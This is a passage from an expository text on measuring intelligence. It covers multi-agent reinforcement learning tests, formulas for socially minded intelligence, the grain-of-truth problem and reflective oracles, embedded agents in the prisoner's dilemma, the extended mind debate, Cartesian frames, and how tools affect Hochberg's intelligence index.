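Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the collapse on the number of situations that the learners had to distinguish. Each learner keeps a table of how good every action is in every situation it has met, and a situation includes where all the other agents are. If we count only the agents' positions, a learner alone with Good and Evil can meet at most 648 situations. The maximum rises to 52,488 with three learners, 472,392 with the random agent as well, and more than 38 million with all six agents. In 10,000 steps, a learner in any of these larger groups can't meet most of the possible situations even once. Strong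 competition doesn't explain the collapse, because the follower still did well against the oracle, and the learners did badly even when their only other competitor moved at random.

When the agents cooperated, each receiving the group's average reward, the three learners and the random agent did worse than when they competed. Each learner's reward depended mostly on what the others did, so it was harder for the learner to tell whether its own actions were good. Without the random agent and with far more steps, the learners did slightly better than in competition. Sarsa benefited most, followed by Q-learning.

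In the last experiment, two Q-learning agents competed as a team against two Sarsa agents. The teams did about equally well, but in each team one member typically collected a reward of around 0.13 and the other almost nothing. Teammates pooled their rewards, so the weaker agent lost nothing. It isn't clear whether the weaker agent helped its partner in some other way or just failed to learn.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues take the results as encouraging for the Darwin-Wallace distribution, because if even dull agents make an environment much harder, a useful social test might need only a few generations. But a harder test isn't necessarily a more social one. An agent that moves at random offers nothing to understand, so the best response is to ignore it. The learners failed because they couldn't ignore the random agents. A program that treated similar situations alike might cope much better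 without any more social ability. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guess that people would also cope, which would separate people from the learners more clearly than the earlier trials did.

Learners of this kind can do better in groups. In Chmait and colleagues' experiments, groups of Q-learning and Sarsa agents outperformed isolated ones, but the agents in each group shared a single Q-table and didn't have to split rewards.

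### Socially minded intelligence

In all these tests, an examiner chooses the other agents and then scores the agent being tested. But people partly choose their own companions, and a person with the right friends can achieve more without becoming any cleverer. In *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) want to count this advantage as part of a person's intelligence.

Bingley and colleagues use the term "socially minded intelligence" for the ability to switch between acting as an individual and acting as a group member. They imagine strangers stranded on an island after an emergency landing. A survivor who wants to get home should work with the others while they are trying to escape, but leave them if they decide to stay forever. The group also benefits from members who can separate when necessary, for example to look for food in one place while others explore elsewhere.

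Social intelligence in this sense differs from collective intelligence because a group that performs well can still hinder a member's own goals. A researcher who wants to be first author on many papers might do better in a disorganised laboratory than in an excellent one that shares first authorship equally. It also differs from social intelligence as psychologists usually understand it, because it depends on other agents being present, so even a charming person has none when alone.

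For an individual p, they propose the formula

$$\text{ISMI}_p=A_p\sum_{q} S_{pq}\,G_{pq}$$

where the sum covers every other person q who is present. A is p's ability to perceive, think and act with others, from 0 to 1. S is how far p and q share a social identity, meaning that they see themselves as part of the same "we", also from 0 to 1. G is how well their goals agree, from −1 for opposed goals to 1 for identical ones. Someone with an ability of 0.7, in the company of one person with S and G both at 0.5, scores 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.175.

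The group version averages over the members instead of adding them up:

$$\text{GSMI}=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m\,I_m\,H_m$$

Here I is how strongly member m identifies with the group. H is how well the group's goals match those of whichever identity m has most in mind at the time, such as "I", "my department" or "my company". Bingley and colleagues suggest measuring A by combining existing measures of traits such as emotional intelligence and agreeableness. They expect socially minded intelligence to explain differences in performance that individual and collective intelligence do not.

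The formulas capture less than the idea behind them. The individual score ignores how competent the other people are, so five incompetent people who share someone's goals raise it as much as five experts who do. The score also grows with every sympathetic companion, as Bingley and colleagues point out, so a very large crowd of mild sympathisers would outweigh almost any difference in ability. A person with an ability of 0.3 scores 0.375 among five people like the one in the example, more than twice as much as the abler person with one companion. A determined enemy has no effect on the score of someone who feels no shared identity with them.

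The group formula can fail to measure flexibility, which the definition was meant to capture. Suppose the members of one group always act together, while the members of another do so only when that is best. In a situation where acting together is best, both groups can have the same I and H. Only their A values can then differ, and only if the tests used to determine A measure how flexible the members are. Scoring the groups in several situations that need different behaviour would show the difference more directly.

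Both formulas measure conditions that should help people achieve their goals, not whether people achieve them. Researchers could measure how much a group increases a member's ability by comparing how well that person reaches their own goals with and without the group. They could then check whether the formulas predict this difference, which would be a group advantage from the member's point of view.

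### Choosing a society

Measuring social intelligence, unlike universal intelligence, requires choosing which other agents count and by how much. This choice can completely determine the ranking. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 against a copy of oneself. If half of each agent's opponents are Bs and the rest are split equally between As and Cs, A scores 0.25, B scores 0 and C scores −0.25. If the same three kinds of agent are mixed so that half the opponents are Cs and the rest are split equally between As and Bs, B scores 0.25, C scores 0 and A scores −0.25. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that results like these aren't unusual in football leagues, where two teams may keep drawing with each other while a third beats one and loses to the other.

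Drawing the other agents from a universal distribution would avoid choosing them by hand, but most of them would be very simple programs, and the test would mostly measure how well an agent exploits them. The Darwin-Wallace process should produce more capable agents, although the result depends on when the examiner stops it. It also doesn't guarantee steady progress, because if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each could become common in turn. Both methods still require choosing a reference machine, and that choice now affects the agents as well as the environments.

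A relative score is often enough. A chess club choosing someone to play a particular rival only needs to know who does well against that rival. To claim that one agent is generally more socially intelligent than another, an examiner would have to test both in several very different societies and find that the ranking stayed the same.

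## Agents that must predict one another

In the tests above, an examiner picks the other agents, and the agent being scored only has to learn how they behave. This is harder when the other agents are just as capable and are also trying to predict the agent being scored. Each agent's best policy then depends on the others' policies, which depend on what they expect it to do.

AIXI's theory doesn't cover agents that must predict one another. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so its prior assigns zero weight to any world that contains a second AIXI. Learning can't raise that weight, because it only multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted.

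Suppose a predictor has two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and gives them equal weight. The coin actually alternates, starting with heads. After every pair of tosses the two hypotheses have done equally well, so their weights return to one half each, and the predictor never learns that the coin alternates. If the predictor instead starts with 1% of the weight on the hypothesis that the coin alternates, that hypothesis has about 93% of the weight after ten tosses.

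The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this small weight on the truth a "grain of truth". In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), they studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player has a prior over the others' policies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays what is best on average under its current beliefs. If every prior gives some weight to the policies the others actually follow, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could earn more by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than some small amount ε by such a change.

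AIXIs interacting with other AIXIs don't have a grain of truth, so this result doesn't apply to them. They might still predict one another well, but nothing guarantees it.

### A regress with two players

Giving every player a grain of truth is surprisingly hard. Suppose Lena and Raj play matching pennies, and Lena wins if the coins match. Each considers only two policies for the other, always heads and always tails. Lena's best policy is then to copy whatever Raj showed last, a policy Raj hasn't considered.

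We could add copying to Raj's list. If he then believes that Lena is copying him, his best policy is to switch sides every time, which isn't on Lena's list. If we add switching to her list, she may start showing the opposite of his last coin, a policy missing from his list. Each addition can make another one necessary. We need a list that already contains the best policies of players who use it to predict each other.

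The players can't avoid the problem by running each other's programs either. Lena's program would simulate Raj's, which would simulate Lena's, and neither would ever choose a coin.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses two easy ways to choose which policies each player considers, neither of which helps. One is to consider only the other player's part in a particular Nash equilibrium, which makes the beliefs consistent but leaves the players nothing to learn. The other is to consider every possible policy, but there are too many for a prior to give each one positive weight.

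Small lists can work in particular games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where players cooperate by staying silent and defect by blaming each other. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use these rewards:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooperating | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for defecting | 3 | 1 |

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which two players repeat this game forever, and each assumes the other follows a policy from a fixed list. Every policy on the list cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. All but one also start defecting at a set step, even if the other player has not defected. Once either player defects, every policy on the list defects forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that,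 a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. The best policy is therefore always on the list, whatever the player believes about which policy the other follows. Two players who each follow their best policy either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

Adding "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move, breaks this arrangement. A player who has defected against tit for tat can switch to cooperating, earning 0 for one step and then 2 a step, instead of the 1 a step from continued defection. Switching is worthwhile if the player gives enough weight to later rewards, but no policy on the list does it.

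### The reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues avoided the regress with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult, even about questions that no program could settle. Each question to a reflective oracle is whether a given program, run on a given input, will output 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. That program may consult the same oracle, so the oracle's answers can affect the output it is being asked about.

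For programs that output either 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability of a 1 is greater than p, the oracle must answer yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p, it must answer no.
- In all other cases it may give either answer, or choose at random.

The last rule applies when the probability of a 1 is exactly p. It can also apply when the program might run forever without output, and the oracle then treats the missing probability as if it belonged to 0 or 1.

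Letting the oracle randomise its answers prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong, because it would always output 1. The only consistent option is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow any answer.

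Randomising also limits what the oracle reveals. For example, the oracle can't be used to find out whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Leike and colleagues proved that one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it by revising its answers forever. At stage k, the program chooses rounded answers to the first k questions and checks them by running the programs involved for k steps. If it can't find consistent answers that extend the earlier ones, it changes the earlier ones. The answers converge, but the program can't determine how close they are to the oracle's at any stage.

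An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β. Let V(α) and V(β) be the expected future rewards after each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+V(\alpha)-V(\beta)\bigr)$$

If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, this probability is 0.6. The oracle must return that the probability is greater than one half, so the agent chooses α. If the two actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle's answer may be random, but either action is a best choice. An ordinary program can get stuck on such ties because it cannot establish that two numbers are equal by approximating them ever more closely.

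### Agents that include their equals among their hypotheses

Leike and colleagues then defined a class of environments made up of every program that can consult the oracle, which includes all computable environments. An agent whose prior covers the whole class can compute its best policy with the oracle's help, so a world that contains several such agents also belongs to the class. Each agent can therefore assign some prior probability to the true environment, even when the other agents are as capable as it is. This solves the grain of truth problem for agents that plan as AIXI does but consider this wider class.

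A grain of truth isn't enough for good play when the agents don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. One player, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The other always shows heads. The first player averages two thirds of a point per round and the second averages one third, although each could win every round against the other's policy.

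Neither player changes its policy, because each has a prior like the one that made AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. That prior puts a large weight on a world in which any change of policy ends all reward forever. The players would have to risk a change to learn that it was harmless.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling will sometimes try switching sides even when it thinks switching is unlikely to pay. It draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to that hypothesis's current weight, and follows the best policy for it for a while before drawing again. If the worlds in which switching pays have 5% of the weight, the agent will act on one of them in about one draw in twenty.

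Leike and colleagues proved that if all agents use Thompson sampling over their class, they converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game. For every ε, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of the best reply to the others approaches 1. The agents don't need to know the rules, or even that other agents exist. Their policies are limit computable.

The theorem sets no limit on how long the agents take to reach equilibrium, and it measures each agent against the best policy available from its current situation. An agent in a trap with no further rewards counts as playing perfectly, since no policy could do better. A group of Thompson samplers could therefore reach an equilibrium by falling into such traps.

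### Bayesian players in a known game

Kalai and Lehrer studied players who know their own payoffs and don't experiment for the sake of learning. In 2016, Leike and colleagues suggested that reflective oracles would work for such players too. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper didn't prove this and wrongly claimed that players must know that the others are Bayesian. They supply the missing construction and proof. Their version also allows more than two actions and a different set of actions for each player.

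In matching pennies, players of this kind who give almost no weight to future rounds learn to show heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a fixed choice that is at least as good as randomising. Once each player thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, both choices have the same expected payoff, and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

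Economists had proved several theorems that seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar listed four conditions that no class of policies can meet at once in games like this. One is that for every randomising policy, the class also has a fixed policy that takes only actions that the randomising one has a reasonable chance of taking. The oracle class doesn't meet this condition because it contains a policy that goes through the list of all programs, one per step, and uses the oracle to do the opposite of what each would do. Any fixed policy in the class appears on that list, so at that step it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes.

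Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. If a tiny random amount is added to every payoff, the two sides of the coin are almost never worth exactly the same, so rational players don't randomise. But then they can't both predict each other and play well, because one would exploit the other's predictable choice. Wyeth and colleagues answer that the theory doesn't allow payoffs to be arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides exactly equal in value. This answer is mathematically valid, but it makes convergence depend on exact ties, which no real player could detect.

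All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption matters because different reflective oracles can answer the same undecided question differently. A shared oracle gives the players a common answer when their mutual predictions alone would leave several possible.

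### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far have beliefs about the world but not about their own future actions. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of planning them all. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own policy. But Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it can't learn anything about other agents from its own actions.

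Meulemans and colleagues combine these beliefs. They call their agents embedded because each one treats itself as part of the world it is predicting. Each agent has hypotheses about whole "universes", which describe the agent and everything around it. When the agent acts, it gives less weight to universes in which it was unlikely to act that way. If other agents behave differently in those universes than in the rest, its own action changes what it expects from them.

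This matters most when agents resemble one another. They may have a common origin, like AI systems made from the same base model or organisms that share genes, or they may have found similar solutions to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity within a universe, made up of a policy π and an environment ν that contains the other agents, as

$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

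Here w(π, ν) is the joint prior weight of π and ν, and w(π) and w(ν) are their separate weights. If knowing one gives no information about the other, S is zero. An embedded agent whose beliefs make S zero everywhere behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

### Cooperating with a twin

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the rewards in the table above. Each agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does: 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

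An embedded agent can reach a different conclusion. Suppose it has good but not perfect evidence that the other agent runs the same program, and gives these weights to four possible universes:

| Universe | Weight | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 1 |
| Only this agent cooperates | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only this agent defects | 0.05 | 3 |

If the agent considers cooperating, only the universes in which it cooperates remain. The other agent also cooperates in 90% of these by weight, so the first agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it considers defecting, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. It therefore cooperates, and so does a twin that reasons the same way.

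An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the world would start from the same weights but treat the other agent's choice as unrelated to its own. Half of the total weight is on the other agent cooperating, so this agent expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and it defects.

The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and one twin's choice has no effect on the other's. Defenders of the causal theory can reply that the other twin has either cooperated or not, and that defecting yields 1 more either way. Philosophers have argued about the two theories for decades, and the mathematics of embedded agents doesn't settle the dispute. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it opens new ways to cooperate,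 but that doesn't show that the rule is rational. They also chose it because it suits current AI models, which estimate what is likely to follow an action but can't easily separate the action's effects from what it reveals.

They also argue that an agent with a simplicity prior should expect others to resemble it, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. This is true, but it may not lead the agent to cooperate. Suppose the agent gives weight c to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the two choices as unrelated. Cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy and loses 1 if it isn't, so it has a positive expected gain only when c is more than one half. If it takes five bits to say "the other agent runs the same program", a copy would start with a weight of roughly 1/32. That is far larger than the weight of any particular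 program a thousand bits long, but far too small for the agent to cooperate without more evidence.

A positive average of S also does not mean that agents will cooperate. If we swap the weights in the table so that the two agents usually make opposite choices, S has the same average as before, about half a bit. But the agent now expects 0.2 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their formula measures any link between an agent and its environment, including one to dissimilar agents.

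Two kinds of equilibrium describe where embedded agents end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to the others'. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is best given the true similarities between the agents, and the agents all agree on what the others would have done if one of them had acted differently. Twins who cooperate can be in an embedded equilibrium, although they aren't in a Nash equilibrium.

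Embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth by extending the reflective oracle to whole universes. As an alternative, they construct a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult the predictor itself.

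### What an equilibrium means for the group

These results describe groups of very capable agents who understand one another, but each agent maximises its own reward and nobody scores the group, so the results are not a theory of collective intelligence. When the players with the short list of policies repeat the prisoner's dilemma, their total reward settles at either 4 or 2 a step, depending on their initial beliefs. Both outcomes are equilibria, and in both the players learn to predict each other perfectly.

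Agents can earn less than they could even when they share a goal and predict each other correctly. Suppose two agents want to meet, and each earns 1 if both go to the station, 2 if both go to the park, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at the station is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent who went to the park alone would earn nothing, but each agent earns half of what it could. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its choice alone, but several agents may still gain by changing together.

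Exact copies who know they are copies would do better here, since each would expect the other to follow it to the park. Being alike is a disadvantage when the agents need to do different things. Suppose there are two jobs, and the agents are rewarded only if they choose different ones. Two copies with the same history and no randomness always choose the same job and get no reward. If they choose at random, they succeed half the time. Two different agents could settle into separate jobs and succeed every time, as Halmes's specialists did when each kept to its own problem.

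The theory also leaves out most of what gives real groups an advantage. Its agents have no limits on computation, and their policies are at best limit computable. A group could therefore never outperform one such agent that saw everything the group's members see. The members can still have different information, but the theory doesn't explain what they gain by dividing the computation.

The class of environments that Leike and colleagues constructed contributes mainly to measuring social intelligence. If it replaced the computable environments in Legg and Hutter's formula, the score would include environments in which the agent interacts with agents as capable as itself. Those environments might still have very little weight. The score would depend on the choice of reflective oracle as well as the reference machine.

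## Tools: part of the agent, part of the world, or counted separately

In the theory of reflective oracles, every agent consults the same imaginary device, called an oracle, and each agent's score includes whatever the oracle contributes. That does no harm as long as all the agents have it, but people's tools differ. If Vera scores 0.5 without a chess program and 0.9 with one, anyone measuring her intelligence has to decide which score to use. They can treat the program as part of the world she acts on, as part of the agent, or as help to record separately and correct for.

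### A tool in the world

If the tool belongs to the environment, Legg and Hutter's formula needs no change, and the score measures skill in using the tool. Suppose the program finds the right move in 90% of positions. Vera always follows it and scores 0.9. A clubmate notices half of its mistakes, finds the right move himself in 60% of those positions and never overrules the program when it is right, so he scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.93. Another player refuses to consult it and scores 0.5. All three had access to the same program, so the differences between their scores come from the players.

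But the formula gives such environments very little weight, for the same reason it gives little to social ones. A tool that takes 100 extra bits to describe, about as much as twelve characters of text, cuts the weight of its environment by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. Skill with the tool can therefore add almost nothing to Υ, and a brilliant tool user scores about the same as an otherwise identical agent that never uses tools.

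Some tools take far fewer bits. A short program can act as a blank notebook, because it only has to return what the agent wrote, and the agent supplies the contents. A dictionary takes more bits because its program must include the contents. A perfect chess program is also short, as we saw with the perfect opponent, but the strong programs people use depend on millions of tuned numbers. Apart from simple tools like the notebook, the formula favours tools that would be far too slow to use.

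The notebook raises another difficulty because the best agent has no use for it. A policy can take the whole history into account, so this agent already remembers everything it could have written down. Notebooks, like groups, help only bounded agents.

An examiner who cares about one particular tool T could give the formula free access to it:

$$\Upsilon(\pi\mid T)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu\mid T)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

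Here K(μ | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment μ when given a description of T as input. Including the tool in an environment therefore hardly lowers that environment's weight. This has much the same effect as choosing a reference machine with T built in, like the one with chess as a basic instruction, and every choice of T gives a different scale. That is fine for a driving test, which measures skill with one kind of tool, but it doesn't give a general measure.

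### A tool in the agent

We can also score the person and the tool together, as we did with groups. An agent can usually ignore a tool that doesn't help, so the pair's best policy is normally at least as good as the person's best policy alone. Without a rule about what counts as part of the agent, people could therefore raise their scores by counting a nearby library as part of themselves.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers suggested such a rule in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before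 he looked it up, just as Inga did before she remembered it, because in both cases stored information and a wish to see the exhibition explain the trip.

The example relies on a general principle that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking inside the head, we should call it thinking there too. Clark and Chalmers also mention research on the computer game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes together. Players take about a second to turn a shape 90 degrees in their imagination, but about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit.

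One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, and that this description adds a needless step in both cases.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the agent. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it and regularly uses it, can easily find the information in it, and trusts what he finds without checking. The information is also there because he accepted it in the past, although they were less sure that this condition was necessary. A book he might one day borrow doesn't meet these conditions.

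Vera's chess program fails at least one of them, because she can't use it in tournaments. The condition about trust also has an awkward effect. The clubmate who sometimes overruled the program used it better than Vera did, but because he checks its suggestions, it has a weaker claim to be part of him. So the better someone is at judging a tool's answers, the less the tool may count towards their intelligence. (People do sometimes doubt their own memories, so a defender could relax the condition.)

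### The objection from coupling

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, object that something can affect a process without being part of it. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing coupling (being causally connected to a process) with constitution (being part of it). In their parody, someone asks why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and the answer is that it was coupled to a mathematician. They also note that the evaporation of liquid in an air conditioner's coil doesn't extend to the compressor, although pipes connect the two.

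Adams and Aizawa propose using meaning, rather than coupling, to decide where thinking happens. They hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while the marks in a notebook mean something only because people follow a convention. They also point out that human memory has typical patterns that a notebook lacks. For example, people recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but a notebook preserves all of it equally well.

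Clark replied that a pencil need not think to be part of a system that thinks, just as a single neuron coupled to a monkey does not see a pattern but is part of the system that does. In his view, coupling matters because it can give an object a role in such a system. To answer the point about meaning, he imagined Martians who store pictures of the text they have read and consult them later. We would presumably say that they remember what they read, even though the meaning of the text depends on convention. We would still say that they had memories if they recalled the middle of a list just as well as its ends.

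The argument from Martians may prove too much. Mark Sprevak argued in *Extended Cognition and Functionalism* (2009) that if we define minds loosely enough to include very unfamiliar ones, we can't keep Clark and Chalmers's conditions, because a Martian's memory could break them. Even a book its owner has never opened might then count as part of the owner's mind.

Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling a tool to an agent isn't enough to make the tool part of the agent, but Clark and Chalmers required more than coupling from the start. The remaining dispute is over how closely a tool's workings must resemble what happens inside a head. Universal intelligence can't settle this because it doesn't depend on how an agent works, and Adams and Aizawa consider differences in those workings decisive.

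An examiner often doesn't need to decide whether a tool is part of the person being tested. Suppose Otto scores 0.95 on everyday tasks with his notebook and 0.2 without it. If he has it nine days out of ten, he averages 0.875, so the higher score describes him fairly well. If he has it only half the time, he averages 0.575, and neither score describes him well. Clark and Chalmers's condition that the tool be constantly available is therefore useful for testing people, whether or not it correctly marks where their minds end.

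Some evaluations deliberately exclude tools. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It scores ten broad abilities separately and does not count the use of tools to compensate for missing ones. For instance, an AI system can make up for having no long-term memory by taking in a very long text each time, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. Excluding such aids makes sense if the aim is to identify missing abilities, since the long text may be a poor substitute when a job depends on weeks of experience. A score that includes web search is more useful to a company that will always run the system with it on.

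### Moving the boundary

The theory of Cartesian frames makes moving the line between agent and environment a formal operation. Scott Garrabrant introduced it in a series of posts in 2020 and published a paper on it with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, *Cartesian Frames*, in 2021. A frame consists of a set O of options the agent can choose from, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a rule that assigns an outcome in a set W to each pair:

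$$F=(O,E,\cdot),\qquad o\cdot e\in W$$

One can write a small frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. Suppose Vera decides in advance either to follow the program's suggestion or to play her own move, and the program suggests either a strong move or a weak one. If the program is part of the agent, the frame might look like this:

| Vera and the program | Weak opponent | Strong opponent |
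|---|---|---|
| Follow a strong suggestion | Win | Win |
| Follow a weak suggestion | Loss | Loss |
| Own move, strong suggestion ignored | Win | Loss |
| Own move, weak suggestion ignored | Win | Loss |

An agent can ensure an outcome if some row has that outcome in every column. Vera and the program can ensure a win, because the top row has a win against both opponents.

Moving the program into the environment is an example of what Garrabrant calls externalizing. We group the rows by Vera's choice, which leaves two rows, "follow" and "own move". Each column now has to include a rule for what the program would suggest after each of her choices, since some tools respond to what their users do. There are four such rules and two opponents, so the table has eight columns. Winning and losing are both still possible, but neither row wins in every column, so Vera can't ensure a win, although she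 and the program together could. A reverse operation, internalizing, moves part of the environment into the agent.

The example also shows a weakness in using frames to measure ability. The pair can ensure a win only because the table treats the program's suggestion as something the pair can choose, whereas a real program suggests whatever its code produces. In this theory, moving a tool into the agent gives the agent more options but doesn't make it better at choosing among them. Universal intelligence avoids the problem by scoring one actual policy. A frame also has no rewards of its own, and the theory has no rule for where to draw the line between agent and world. But we can use it to calculate exactly how a claim about what an agent can do changes when we move that line.

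### Intelligence as information gained

*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) keeps the agent and its tools separate and gives the tools their own term. It treats reaching a goal as removing uncertainty, which can be measured in bits. An agent reaches a goal through a series of subgoals, each offering some useful information. Solving means extracting that information, and planning means choosing a good series of subgoals. In chess, finding a single move is solving, and thinking about how the moves fit together is planning.

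Suppose a mechanic is looking for the one broken part among 64, all equally likely. Each bit of information halves the number of parts that could be broken, so she needs 6 bits. The best plan uses two tests that offer 3 bits each. She instead chooses two tests that offer 2 bits each, reads the first correctly and gets only 1 bit from the second. That gives her 3 bits in all and leaves eight parts that could be broken.

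Her solving score U is the average share of the available information that she obtained from each subgoal:

$$U=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{U_n}{\hat U_n}$$

Here N is the number of subgoals, Uₙ is the information she gained from subgoal n and Ûₙ is the information it offered. She got everything from one test and half from the other, so U is 0.75. (A fuller version also weights each subgoal by how much it contributes to the goal. The example leaves these weights at 1.)

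Her planning score A compares the average information offered by the subgoals she chose with the average on the best path. She chose tests worth 2 bits when she could have had tests worth 3, so A is 2/3. Hochberg combines the two scores as

$$I=U(\alpha+\beta A),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

where α and β are positive constants. With both set to one half, the mechanic's intelligence on this goal is 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3), or 0.625. Solving multiplies everything, so an agent that solves nothing scores zero however well it plans.

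The constants determine how much a poor plan lowers the score. A strong solver with U at 0.9 and A at 0.3 scores 0.774 if β is 0.2, but 0.396 if β is 0.8. A strong planner with U at 0.6 and A at 1 scores 0.6 in both cases. The ranking therefore depends on β, and Hochberg acknowledges that any definition with several components has this problem. He asks whether we should rank a smart method that gives a wrong answer above a dumb method that gives the right one, and notes that the dumb method would get full marks on a multiple-choice test.

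He also wants to reflect how hard the goal was for the agent. The complexity C of a goal is the least information needed to achieve it, which is 6 bits for the mechanic's fault. The expected ability Q is how well an agent with this expertise should do on goals of this kind. The difficulty is then

$$D=\frac{C}{Q}$$

If the mechanic's Q is 2, the fault has a difficulty of 3 for her. It would have a difficulty of 6 for an apprentice whose Q was 1. Multiplying performance by difficulty and dividing by expected ability again gives an index of achievement relative to difficulty:

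$$\hat I=\frac{D\,I}{Q}=\frac{C\,I}{Q^2}$$

The mechanic's index is 3 × 0.625 / 2, or about 0.94. An apprentice who did equally well on the same fault would have the same I but an index of 3.75, because people would expect less of an apprentice.

### How a tool changes the index

Hochberg assumes that a proxy P, such as a tool, changes two things. It lowers the difficulty of the goal from C/Q to C/(hP + Q), where the constant h turns the proxy's help into the same units as ability. It also changes the agent's performance from I to some new value, I{P}. The index becomes

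$$\hat I_P=\frac{C}{hP+Q}\cdot\frac{I\{P\}}{Q}$$

A tool therefore raises the index by improving performance and lowers it by making the goal easier. To see which effect is larger, divide the index with the tool by the index without it:

$$\frac{\hat I_P}{\hat I}=\frac{I\{P\}}{I}\cdot\frac{Q}{hP+Q}$$

The complexity of the goal cancels out. The index rises only if this ratio is greater than 1, which means that

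$$\frac{I\{P\}}{I}>1+\frac{hP}{Q}$$

If Q and hP are both 2, the right-hand side is 2, so performance must more than double. The table applies this to two agents on a goal with a complexity of 6. Performance can't go above 1.

| | Performance alone | Performance with the tool | Index alone | Index with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that starts at 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Agent that starts at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.675 |

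The tool raises the better agent's performance from 0.6 to the maximum of 1, but the agent's index still falls. To keep the index from falling, performance would have to double to 1.2, which is impossible. The weaker agent's performance rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and its index more than doubles.

### A fair correction or a defect

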